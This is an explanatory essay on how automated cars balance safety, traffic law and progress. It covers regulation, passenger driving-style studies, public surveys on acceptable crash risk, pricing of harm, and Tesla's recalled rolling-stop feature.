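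States write the traffic codes and, for now, many of the rules on driverless cars. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to deploy them and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The state's 2018 deployment rules required companies to certify that their cars were designed to obey the Vehicle Code, except when necessary to enhance the safety of occupants or other road users. This exception is close to Gerdes's position but looser, because a manoeuvre can enhance safety without preventing an imminent collision.

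After a crash, a California jury applies a more general test. D'Amato and colleagues report that the state's jury instructions define negligence as failing to use reasonable care, which may include swerving as well as braking.

### How the public is consulted

Anyone could respond to the British consultation, and the department said respondents didn't need technical expertise. It had also run a public call for evidence in 2025 and commissioned six workshops in three places, where members of the public discussed the "careful and competent" standard at length. Participants moderately supported it, and supported it more once they understood that it meant better than average, but they also found it somewhat ambiguous. One suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

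In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the "careful and competent" safety standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one. The department also cited a survey report which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support for the vehicles. It kept the proposed minimum at that level, partly because industry respondents had argued that nobody could define or measure anything higher, and partly because it expected a stricter standard to delay the vehicles and their safety benefits.

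This is a trade-off between caution and progress on a national scale. The department published its reasons and asked people to challenge them, which is more than a company usually does when it changes a weight. But people choose whether to answer a government consultation, and a car maker can afford to prepare a much better response than a pedestrian can. The workshops partly correct this, since the department sought out people's views instead of waiting for them to write in.

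In the United States, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) gave the public 30 days to comment on the draft UN text. The agency asked about technical merit, conflicts with existing American standards, effects on innovation, and supporting data, but not about how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk. At the UN, governments cast the votes, while industry associations and other organisations can attend meetings and submit technical papers.

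### How much the law leaves open

None of these tests is precise enough to set w. The American model traffic code requires a following distance that is "reasonable and prudent", and a developer has to turn that into metres. As with IEEE 2846, two companies acting in good faith could choose quite different distances. D'Amato and colleagues accept that such translation takes human judgment and think courts should assess the result as they would a driver's decision.

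The UN rules have the same gap. One provision forbids cars from disrupting traffic unreasonably, which involves a trade-off between progress and caution. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal to clarify that the rule still allows normal behaviour, such as slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn across traffic. The clarification would not set a limit on how long the car may wait. Another British proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the competent and careful standard, and would let different manufacturers use different approaches.

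Regulators can be more specific. China has presented a method for testing compliance with traffic rules that, according to GlobalAutoRegs, covers 12 core driving tasks with 398 evaluation criteria. The European Commission has tested numerical indicators of danger on recordings that included 1,402 crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Work like this can show which gaps are dangerous, but someone still has to decide how much to slow traffic to avoid them.

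Even a perfectly precise code would leave many choices open, because several trajectories are usually legal. A car approaching a red light can brake early and gently or late and firmly without breaking any rule. D'Amato and colleagues let the car maker set the comfort margin, and suggest that it could reflect the brand's driving style.

American states also have their own traffic codes, and an appeals court's ruling binds only its own state. Florida courts have upheld a police stop of a driver who parked more than 12 inches from the kerb, but a developer couldn't assume that other states are as strict. Gerdes could reasonably reply that places with different traffic should have different rules, and that software can switch between them more reliably than a visiting driver can. Developers face a greater difficulty when a state's courts have never considered a question. This will happen often,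 because few traffic violations go to trial and fewer are appealed.

Courts also tend to decide after somebody has been hurt. A company that misjudges what is reasonable may repeat the mistake across its whole fleet before the first case reaches a jury, whereas a human driver makes it once. Approval before sale reduces this risk, but only if the assessors can tell how the car makes its choices. That is hardest with end-to-end systems, and in October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN's experts consider whether such systems need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal's concerns include how hard it is to see how these systems reach decisions and how hard it would be to find the cause of an accident.

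## Whether passengers should get the driving style they want

The law usually lets a car maker choose whether its cars brake early or late for a red light, and the maker could pass that choice on to the passenger. One way is to record how each owner drives and copy it, so that someone who follows other cars closely gets a car that does the same. This only makes sense if people want to be driven the way they drive, and some evidence suggests that many don't.

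### The style people think is theirs

For *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu, Yang and colleagues had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile route in a simulator made up of a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. The students came back later as passengers and rode through parts of the route in four styles: defensive, aggressive, another student's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was theirs. They also changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed out wobbles in the steering to make the students' own driving harder to recognise.

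The researchers scored each drive's defensiveness by averaging measures such as the gap to the car ahead and the speed in turns. The styles that students rated highest were, on average, significantly more defensive than their own driving. Students also rated how closely each style resembled theirs. On each of the four tasks, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. One student, riding in a replay of their own lane change, said the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

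Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the study had only 15 students, and their preference for a more defensive style was significant on only two of the four tasks. On another task, several students had driven more cautiously than the car meant to be defensive, and on average the students chose a more aggressive style than their own. Nine students preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. The other six put their own style first, or tied for first, on all four tasks, which is far more than would be expected if students had chosen at random among four styles.

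If the main result holds, it is a serious problem for learning from demonstrations. Suppose somebody follows the car ahead at a gap of 1 second when driving, but would like 1.5 seconds as a passenger. Inverse reinforcement learning could perfectly recover the weights behind the 1-second gap, but no number of recordings would contain evidence of the preference for 1.5 seconds. Asking owners to describe their own style may not help either, since so many students misjudged theirs. Basu and colleagues recommend other kinds of input from users. They also think the confusion could be convenient, because owners who get the style they prefer will probably believe it is their own.

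### Simulators and real roads

Later simulator studies mostly had similar results. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 14 people adjust an automated car's style on a touchscreen after driving the simulator themselves. The automated drives were slower and smoother than the manual ones, kept closer to the lane centre and left longer gaps. The speed and gaps are better evidence of what people wanted, because a computer steers more steadily than a person at almost any setting, and lane position was not among the settings the researchers list.

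Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, tested steering on country roads in a more realistic simulator that moved with the simulated car. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 rode in four styles, including a replay of their own driving. The passive style cut corners less, accelerated more gently and moved further away from oncoming traffic.

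| Style | Comfort (out of 10) | Trust in the system (out of 5) | Car's grasp of the situation (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | 8.40 | 3.95 | 4.19 |
| Always in the lane centre | 7.92 | 3.89 | 3.94 |
| Replay of own driving | 7.06 | 3.55 | 3.75 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 3.04 | 3.25 |

Participants thought the car understood the road less well when it replayed their own driving. They recognised the similarity about 48% of the time.

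Familiarity may still matter. *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared three automated styles with the manual driving of 24 people in a simulator. Participants felt more comfortable when the car's speed, position in the lane and changes in acceleration were closer to their own. None of the three styles was a replay of the participant's driving, so the study can't show whether an exact copy would have been even more comfortable. People might well want something close to their own driving but a bit gentler, which would fit both this result and Basu's.

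The closest test on public roads did not replicate Basu's result. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023) studied 42 Mercedes-Benz employees on a motorway near Stuttgart. The participants drove normally for the first half of a 71 km route, then demonstrated on the way back how they would like an automated car to drive. On a scale from 0 for very defensive to 1 for very aggressive, their normal driving averaged 0.38 and their demonstrations 0.36, and the difference was not significant.

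The participants then rode the route in the passenger seat of a defensive car, which scored 0.18. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and the participants believed the car was more automated than it was. On a scale from −3 to 3, the 23 people whose own driving resembled the car's gave it an average comfort rating of 2.26, while the 19 more aggressive drivers gave it 1.83. The gap could mean that people prefer their own style, but aggressive drivers may also be harder to please in general. Haselberger and colleagues found that people with an angry driving style tended to give lower comfort ratings whatever the car did.

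The demonstrations are also doubtful evidence, because people who misjudge their own style may not be able to act out the one they want. One possible reason is that driving feels different to somebody who isn't in control. Participants in the same study seemed to know this, since they rated their own driving as sportier when they imagined how a passenger would describe it (2.90 out of 5, against 2.62). Of the 42 participants, 26 chose the defensive car's style as one they would want, although it was on average much more cautious than their own.

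In Delft, the Netherlands, 27 people over 60 took a 20-minute ride on public roads in a van that they believed was driving itself. A person hidden behind a screen was actually driving, with instructions to brake gently and keep large gaps. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, report that participants mostly found the driving smooth and cautious, and judged it against their own. One said it was riskier than they were used to, and another found it too cautious. They experienced only one style, so the interviews can't show whether they would have rejected a copy of their own driving. Basu's finding therefore remains unconfirmed on real roads, although cautious driving was popular in both studies.

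### Cars with a style setting

A developer can offer several driving styles with a single planner. A style-conditioned planner takes the desired style as an extra input, much as Rowe and colleagues' network took a set of weights. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset and a benchmark for such planners. The style is a list of three numbers, one each for aggressive, normal and conservative, with a 1 for the chosen style and 0 for the others. During training, the network sees each recording with its style label, so it learns which kind of driving goes with which label. After training, someone can change the label to get a different trajectory through the same scene.

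Hao and colleagues labelled nearly 30,000 scenes from Singapore and the United States, once with rules based on speed, gaps and similar measures and once with an AI model that analysed the video. They classed a scene as aggressive if either method gave that label, but as conservative only if both methods agreed. They classed the rest as normal, and people checked difficult cases. In the final labels, 14.6% of scenes were aggressive and 5.5% were conservative, but part of this imbalance may come from the looser rule for aggressive driving.

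These labels describe how somebody drove, and nobody asked passengers whether they liked it. A planner trained on them can learn what aggressive driving looks like. But if an owner's recordings determine which label the car uses, the developer again faces the problem that Basu and colleagues identified.

The benchmark adapts the NAVSIM score. Collisions and leaving the road count the same for every style, but the targets for progress, comfort and time-to-collision vary by style because Hao and colleagues regard risk tolerance as part of driving style. The benchmark therefore grades a planner by smaller margins when the passenger likes them, even though those margins also protect people in other cars.

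Hao and colleagues also forced their best planner to use one style in every scene:

| Style | No-collision score (out of 100) | Progress (out of 100) | Overall score (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | 97.38 | 84.01 | 83.04 |
| Normal | 97.66 | 84.21 | 83.52 |
| Conservative | 98.23 | 81.36 | 83.90 |

The aggressive setting lost 2.62 points for at-fault collisions, about 48% more than the 1.77 lost by the conservative setting. It also made no more progress than the normal setting, though the progress measure uses different targets for different styles. The size of the collision gap is uncertain because the scenes are recordings in which other road users can't react, and because a planner may drive badly when forced into a style that doesn't suit the scene. Still, one would expect an aggressive style to lose more points for collisions.

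Some cars already offer simpler versions of this choice. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, usually lets the driver choose that distance. Tesla's supervised driving software has offered profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max, that change the car's speed and how readily it changes lanes. Both settings also affect people outside the car.

### Passengers and everyone else

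The best-known evidence of a conflict between passengers and other people comes from six online surveys of Americans in 2015, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016). The surveys asked about cars that could save pedestrians only by killing their own passengers. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save only one pedestrian.

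People were much less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with a family member and rated from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both to save more lives, and 50 for one that would protect its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among different ways of programming the car. They gave the self-sacrificing program a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

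Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people would like everyone else to have the car that saves the most lives, but want to ride in one that protects them. A government could require the self-sacrificing program, but most participants disliked that idea too. In the last survey, the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. If sales fell in the same proportion, each regulated car would have to save about 2.8 times as many lives as an unregulated one to make up for the lost sales. Sacrifices are probably too rare to achieve that, so the rule might cause more deaths overall by keeping safer cars off the road.

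Answers about imaginary purchases are a poor guide to sales, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that attitudes at the start of a new public issue may not last. The participants also knew exactly who would die in each case. Real driving involves small probabilities of harm, and a passenger far more often gains a few seconds or a smoother ride than has their life saved. People who would resist dying for ten strangers might still be happy to wait for a pedestrian.

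Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) studied milder conflicts of this kind in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* They showed 116 people sketches of a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or an airport. About half imagined being a passenger, and the rest a pedestrian near the cart. Both groups mostly wanted the cart to follow the flow of people instead of pushing through it. They also felt that yielding was safer than swerving around somebody, and that it was safer to stop completely for a child.

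When one pedestrian blocked the cart's way, each group tended to defer to the other. Most passengers thought the cart should wait behind the pedestrian, while most pedestrians said they would step aside, often because they disliked having a cart behind them. But pedestrians felt less safe than passengers when the cart came up behind a group, whether it followed quietly or signaled to get through. The groups could therefore agree on what the cart should do and still disagree about how much distance it should keep. Participants were responding to sketches of a vehicle with a top speed of 9.5 mph, so the agreement may not extend to a car passing a cyclist at 40 mph.

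Passengers also seem to dislike some of the driving that endangers pedestrians. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), participants rated their comfort continuously during calm and dynamic automated drives. Encountering a pedestrian didn't change the lowest comfort rating on calm drives, but caused the most severe discomfort on dynamic ones. Some participants said that seeing the calm car brake in time for the pedestrian increased their trust in it. A passenger who wants to feel safe will often choose a setting that is also safer for people outside the car. Their interests conflict when the passenger can't see the danger or is in enough of a hurry to accept it.

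### Limiting the choice to comfort

A sensible compromise would let passengers control what only they feel, such as jolts, but not the risks to other people, so that a pedestrian's safety doesn't depend on a passenger's mood. This is hard to arrange when the car scores its options by a weighted sum of comfort and safety, because a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh an increase in danger.

In the puddle example, staying in lane carries a penalty of 6 for delay and 3 for discomfort, and crossing the line carries a penalty of 0.5 + 3w. Suppose the developers fix w at 5 and let passengers set only the discomfort penalty. The total is 9 for staying and 15.5 for crossing, so the car stays in its lane. A passenger with a bad back then raises the discomfort penalty from 3 to 12. The total for staying rises to 18, so the car pulls into the oncoming lane. This puts the oncoming driver at more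 risk, even though the passenger didn't change the weight on danger or rule-breaking.

Ranked rules avoid this if comfort ranks below safety and lane keeping. Developers who use a weighted sum could get a similar result by discarding every trajectory that is riskier for others than the default choice, then applying the passenger's settings to the rest. Either way, the passenger with the bad back could have the car crawl through the water more gently, but couldn't make it cross the line.

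A more basic objection is that few settings affect comfort alone. Following distance, for example, also affects safety, though many passengers experience it as a matter of comfort. Vasile and colleagues varied their car's gap between one and two seconds, which is about 36 m and 72 m at 130 km/h. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², and the automated car reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². With the two-second gap, it stops 27 m short of the car in front. With the one-second gap, it hits that car at about 38 km/h.

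A comfortable driving style also affects how other road users interpret a car's actions, according to experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025). A car that slows early gives a pedestrian more time to see that it is stopping. But gentle driving can cause problems too. One of the experts advised against yielding unnecessarily when it might confuse or unsettle the passengers. Very long gaps between cars also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry.

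This objection still leaves passengers some choice, as long as somebody else sets the limits for each option after checking how it affects people outside the car. A maker could let passengers lengthen the default gap up to some maximum but not shorten it, and let them soften the braking as long as the car still stops in time. Most people in these studies liked cautious driving, so such limits would probably rule out little that they want.

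The limits would matter more to aggressive drivers and anybody in a hurry. One passenger in Delft wanted a relaxed ride on holiday, but said that somebody late for an appointment might end up "driving through the orange light". A style setting without limits would let that person choose more risk for everybody at the junction.

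## Whether human judgments can set an acceptable crash risk

Anyone who limits the driving styles a passenger can choose also limits crash risk, and so has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The people who bear that risk are the natural ones to ask, but the methods that work for learning what they think about lane position reveal very little about how they would treat a small chance of a crash.

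Suppose raters compare a clip of a car that waits ten seconds at a junction with a clip of one that pulls out and crashes. If 99% prefer the wait, and each second of delay counts as one unit, the Bradley-Terry model sets the penalty for the crash at 10 plus the natural logarithm of 99, or about 14.6 units. If the other 1% pressed the wrong button, that penalty reflects how often raters make mistakes, not how bad they think a crash is. If everybody prefers the wait, the model gives only a lower limit, and a penalty of 50 fits the answers about as well as a billion. To find an upper limit, developers would need to show a wait so long that some raters preferred the crash, and with a penalty of a billion that clip would have to last about 32 years.

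Asking people whether saving two seconds is worth a one-in-a-million risk of a crash would be more useful, but a clip can't show that risk because it ends either with a crash or without one. Knox and colleagues could check whether a reward function ranked a parked car above a crashed one without consulting anybody, but to judge its indifference point they needed to know how much risk humans tolerate. They took very rough bounds from American law, which lets 16-year-olds drive sober but not drunk. Society's limit presumably lies between the crash rates of sober and drunk 16-year-old drivers.

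Measuring a car's actual crash rate is slow too. If crashes happen independently at one per million kilometres, the chance of having none in n million kilometres is e⁻ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3. So a car must cover about 3 million km without a crash before its developers can say, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below one per million. A single crash raises the requirement to about 4.7 million km. Even a car that crashes half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of covering 3 million km without a crash.

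Small improvements in safety take much longer to confirm than large ones. If human drivers crash once per million km and the car crashes 10% less often, it takes roughly 240 million km of driving to distinguish the difference from chance. Deaths are far rarer than crashes, so confirming a difference in death rates takes even more driving. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that runs well into the billions of miles. Test fleets can't drive that far, so the public has to accept the cars before anyone can confirm how safe they are.

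### Asking people directly

Researchers can instead describe the chances in words. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, extended the survey to 549 people in South Korea. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. Half the participants, chosen at random, considered traffic with human drivers, and the rest considered traffic with self-driving cars.

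Each participant read a series of statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes". The options were "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept", and the researchers counted the last two as acceptance. For deaths, the risk ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. They fitted a curve to each group's answers and read off the risk that a given share of people would accept. Dividing the figure for human drivers by the figure for self-driving cars shows how much safer the cars would have to be:

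| Harm | South Korea | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property damage only | 3.5 times as safe | 3.5 times as safe |
| Injury | 4.0 times | 2.4 times |
| Death | 5.5 times | 4.7 times |

Liu and colleagues summarise their result for deaths as people wanting self-driving cars to be 4 to 5 times as safe as human drivers. They got that figure by comparing the answers of two groups, one that considered only self-driving cars and one that considered only human-driven cars. No participant compared the two or gave the figure directly.

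The answers are much less believable as absolute limits. Half of the South Korean participants who considered human driving accepted a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100,000, when the actual risk there was 8.5 in 100,000. In China, the actual risk was about 90 times what half the participants accepted. A regulator who took these answers literally would have to ban human driving. The researchers attribute the gap to people's need to travel, which leads them to tolerate more risk than they call acceptable.

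In a further test, the researchers told 120 young South Koreans that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. These participants rated the acceptability of the risk at 4.61 out of 10, almost the same as the 4.62 that an earlier group had given a taxi with an average human driver. The match is limited confirmation because the initial difference between the two taxis was small. When the self-driving taxi was only as safe as the average driver, it had scored 4.01, against 4.57 for the human-driven one.

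The researchers also asked how much participants trusted each driver. Lower trust in the self-driving taxi statistically accounted for the lower acceptance of its risk, and fear did not. This makes the demand for extra safety hard to interpret. Someone who doubts that the car is as safe as claimed may ask for five times the safety of a human driver to allow for exaggeration, even if they would accept the same actual risk from both. In that case, a developer who built the factor of five into the crash penalty would be treating distrust as a value judgment about risk. Dandekar and colleagues warned of a similar mistake with raters who doubt a car's competence.

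### How the question changes the answer

In their first survey, Shariff and colleagues asked 1,745 Americans to use a percentage slider to set the minimum safety at which they would ride with a ride-hailing service. They explained that being 10% safer meant having one tenth fewer accidents than a typical driver. Only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a car that was 10% safer. On this scale, a car four to five times as safe as a typical driver would have 75% to 80% fewer crashes.

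Respondents also estimated what share of crashes would be prevented if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Those who rated themselves more highly wanted a safer car. Shariff and colleagues treat these self-ratings as inflated, but most drivers can be safer than average if a minority causes most of the crashes. If 10% of drivers cause 60% of crashes, the other 90% cause 40%, so they crash at 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 44%, of the average rate. A car that is 50% safer than average would then be slightly more dangerous than those drivers, and it would be sensible for them to refuse to ride in it.

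The second survey avoided this problem by asking 896 people what share of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%. Since only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, many respondents must have been overconfident. But the new scale also changed the standard for the car, because being safer than 80% of drivers is different from having 80% fewer crashes. The introduction to the question still gave examples in percentages of risk, so some respondents may have confused the two measures. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people in the first survey had also confused them.

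In an experiment with 1,925 people, half the participants were told about the common tendency to overrate oneself. Those who were told rated themselves about 12 points lower on average and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't differ significantly from the other group's. Overconfidence is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the demands on self-driving cars, though it may still contribute.

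British surveys compare self-driving cars with a better-than-average driver. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey that asked a representative sample of 1,000 people to compare the cars with a "competent and careful human driver". The share who would use a self-driving car was 3.7% if it was slightly less safe than that driver, 36.8% if it was equally safe, 56.5% if it was slightly safer, and three in four if it was much safer. These answers can't be converted into a crash rate because "slightly" and "much" were not given numerical values.

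The same respondents, on average, underestimated how dangerous British roads are. Officially, 29,711 people were killed or seriously injured in 2023, but the average guess was 11,402. Someone who believes the lower figure and wants half as many casualties has about 5,700 in mind. That is 81% below the official count and would make the cars about five times as safe. A regulator would therefore get a much stricter target by asking this person for a number of casualties than by asking for a percentage reduction.

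Information can also change whether people accept a standard. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) gives more detail on the workshops that informed Britain's draft principles. The share of participants who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. The 84 participants were not a representative sample, but the size of the change suggests that a quick survey would have missed the views they held after proper discussion.

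Participants still disagreed about what they had approved. One thought half of drivers were careful and competent, while others wanted "careful and competent" to mean the top 5%. Casualty figures didn't resolve the disagreement, since those who already thought most drivers were good found the number proportionate and the rest found it high. Most participants described safe driving as a set of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and leaving space, and had a limited grasp of collision rates. Lay people may be better at identifying dangerous driving than at setting an acceptable crash rate.

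*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (Rafe and Das, 2026) uses a nationally representative American survey from 2024. It reports almost no overall link between concern that local driving is getting worse and people's opinion of AI drivers compared with human ones. Concern went with a slightly better opinion of AI drivers, but also with less enthusiasm for AI in general, which lowered that opinion by nearly as much. The analysis is correlational, so it doesn't show what would happen if roads actually became more dangerous. Rafe and Das also cite earlier work in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than drivers did, so the results depend partly on which road users are asked.

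People may also care about how a harm happens, not only how likely it is. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. The second vaccine is safer if both kinds of failure are equally bad, but harm caused by the vaccine feels like a betrayal. Someone who applies the same reasoning to cars might reject a fleet that prevents a hundred ordinary crashes but causes one that no human driver would have caused. People disagree about whether this preference is a bias to correct or a value to respect, and a survey can't settle that.

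### Putting a price on harm

Governments already use the value of a statistical life to turn attitudes to small risks into a number. It is the amount people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $11.6 million for 2020 and $14.2 million for 2025, the latest year in its table. The figure is meant for weighing small risks spread over many people, not as the price of killing a particular person.

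The money-based reward function that Knox and colleagues suggested would use such prices to estimate how a trajectory changes the expected net profit of everyone it affects, with delay, discomfort, damage and injury all converted into money. Developers would have no weights to tune, but they would still have to avoid counting a dented bumper twice, as part of the crash and as a repair bill. Some harms are also hard to price, such as the penalties for breaking the law, which include fines, time in court and sometimes prison.

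The puddle example shows what official prices would do. Caltrans, California's transportation department, lists the federal value of time on local personal trips as $21.80 an hour. At that rate, $14.2 million buys about 650,000 hours, so one death counts as much as 2.3 billion seconds of delay, or 74 years. The earlier calculation used an invented crash penalty of a billion seconds. With a one-in-a-billion chance per second of a head-on crash that kills one person, and a price of 1 for breaking the rule, the result is:

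w = (2.3 billion ÷ 1 billion) + 1 = 3.3

This value of w is above the threshold of 2.83, so the car now stays in its lane and drives through the water. With the invented penalty, w was 2 and the car left its lane.

If a second passenger gets in, each second of delay costs twice as much money, while a crash that kills one person costs the same. Measured in seconds of this car's delay, the crash penalty falls to about 1.2 billion and w to about 2.2, so the car crosses. The extra passenger therefore exposes an oncoming driver to a risk that the car would otherwise have avoided.

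The objection about distribution is that a sum over everyone affected lets passengers' gains offset the danger to another person, even though the passengers never compensate that person. Willingness to pay also depends on income. The Department of Transportation publishes one value of a statistical life for each year, whoever is at risk, but a company that estimated prices from its own customers could give wealthy passengers' time more weight than a poorer pedestrian's safety.

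Consent is a separate problem. The value of a statistical life reflects what people would give up to reduce their own risk, which doesn't mean they have agreed to let others impose risks on them at the same price. A defender could answer that most people are sometimes the passenger and sometimes the oncoming driver, so everybody gains over time from applying the same value. This argument works fairly well between motorists but badly for people who always walk, because they share the risk on every trip and never get the quicker ride.

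### Dividing the risk by principle

A planner can account for who bears the risk as well as the total. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, at the Technical University of Munich, present such a planner in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023). It estimates the risk that each trajectory poses to each road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the likely harm. It then combines five principles: minimise the total risk, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, take account of responsibility for the danger, and keep risks below a maximum acceptable level.

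The first three principles can conflict even in a simple case. In this invented example, a car passes a cyclist, and the numbers are risks of serious harm per billion such encounters:

| Trajectory | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Total | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass close | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Pass wide | 3.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Follow, then pass | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Minimising the total risk favours the close pass, which leaves most of the danger with the cyclist. Giving priority to the worst off favours the wide pass, because its highest individual risk, 3.5, is the lowest. Equality alone favours following the cyclist first, although that is worse for both people than passing wide. This problem, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection, is a good reason not to use equality by itself.

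Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Simulation can show how a given balance of principles distributes risk, but not whether that balance is fair. Somebody still has to choose how much each principle counts and set the maximum risk for each person. In the example, a maximum of 3.75 would allow only the wide pass, while 5 would allow all three. The advantage over a plain sum is that cyclists can see which principle protects them and argue for giving it more weight.

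### A fixed limit and what it averages over

Survey answers vary so much with the wording that many experts would prefer a fixed limit that the public can debate once and regulators can then enforce. The best-known candidate is a positive risk balance, which requires automated driving to cause less harm than human driving would. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted this idea in 2017. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act similarly requires that roads be safer with the vehicles than without them.

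The main argument for a low threshold is that more people would die during a delay. Shariff and colleagues report RAND's estimate that allowing autonomous cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting for near-perfect safety, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Part of the gain comes from the cars improving faster once many of them are in use. On that view, requiring cars to be four or five times as safe, to match the preference found in surveys, would lead to many avoidable deaths.

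Liu and colleagues reply that a lenient limit could backfire, because cars that are 10% safer would still have many crashes, and people judge those crashes more harshly than similar ones with human drivers. Public opinion can also change quickly. In polls by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. A fatal crash involving an Uber test car occurred between the two polls. RAND's projection depends on people using the cars, and a frightened public might not. But this argument is about consequences, so better experience with the cars could weaken it. Shariff and colleagues note that nervous passengers often become comfortable soon after they get in.

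A crash limit for a whole fleet also does not determine the planner's weights. If the limit is one crash per million km and the cars crash once every 2 million km, their maker could double the risk to save time and still comply.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the more fundamental criticism that an average can hide risk moved from one group to another. A hypothetical taxi fleet that injured fewer people overall but more pedestrians would have a positive risk balance, yet the pedestrians would have good reason to object. Koopman also argues that a good overall record doesn't excuse negligent driving in a particular case, just as it wouldn't excuse a human driver. Both points favour requiring, in addition to a good average, that no group faces more risk than it does now and that the cars meet their duty of care on every trip.

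Showing that a car meets a separate limit for each group takes far more evidence. If pedestrians are the victims in one crash in ten, a human rate of one crash per million km means one pedestrian crash per 10 million km. A car would have to drive about 30 million km without hitting a pedestrian to show that it does better than human drivers. Regulators could also set limits for children or wheelchair users, but these groups make up a smaller share of victims, so showing that a car is safe for them would take the longest.

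## What deployed cars do when traffic law and common practice differ

Regulators often judge automated cars by their traffic violations, because anyone with a phone can film a violation, while a small change in crash risk can take years to measure. Ordinary drivers commit many of these violations every day, such as speeding, rolling through stop signs and crossing solid lines. An automated car might break a rule because its developers decided it should, because it learned the habit from recorded drivers, or because it misread the scene. Each cause needs a different remedy, even though the resulting violations can look identical on video.

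### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla released a feature that let a car pass through a junction with stop signs on every approach without stopping. It was available to a limited group of owners testing Tesla's supervised driving software, Full Self-Driving (Beta). Tesla listed the conditions in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The driver had to switch the feature on, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph with a good enough view of the junction. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

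Tesla chose this priority when it wrote the conditions for breaking the rule. In terms of the puddle sum, the company gave breaking the rule a weight close to zero and relied on the conditions to keep the chance of a crash small. Owners also had part of the choice, because they could leave the function off.

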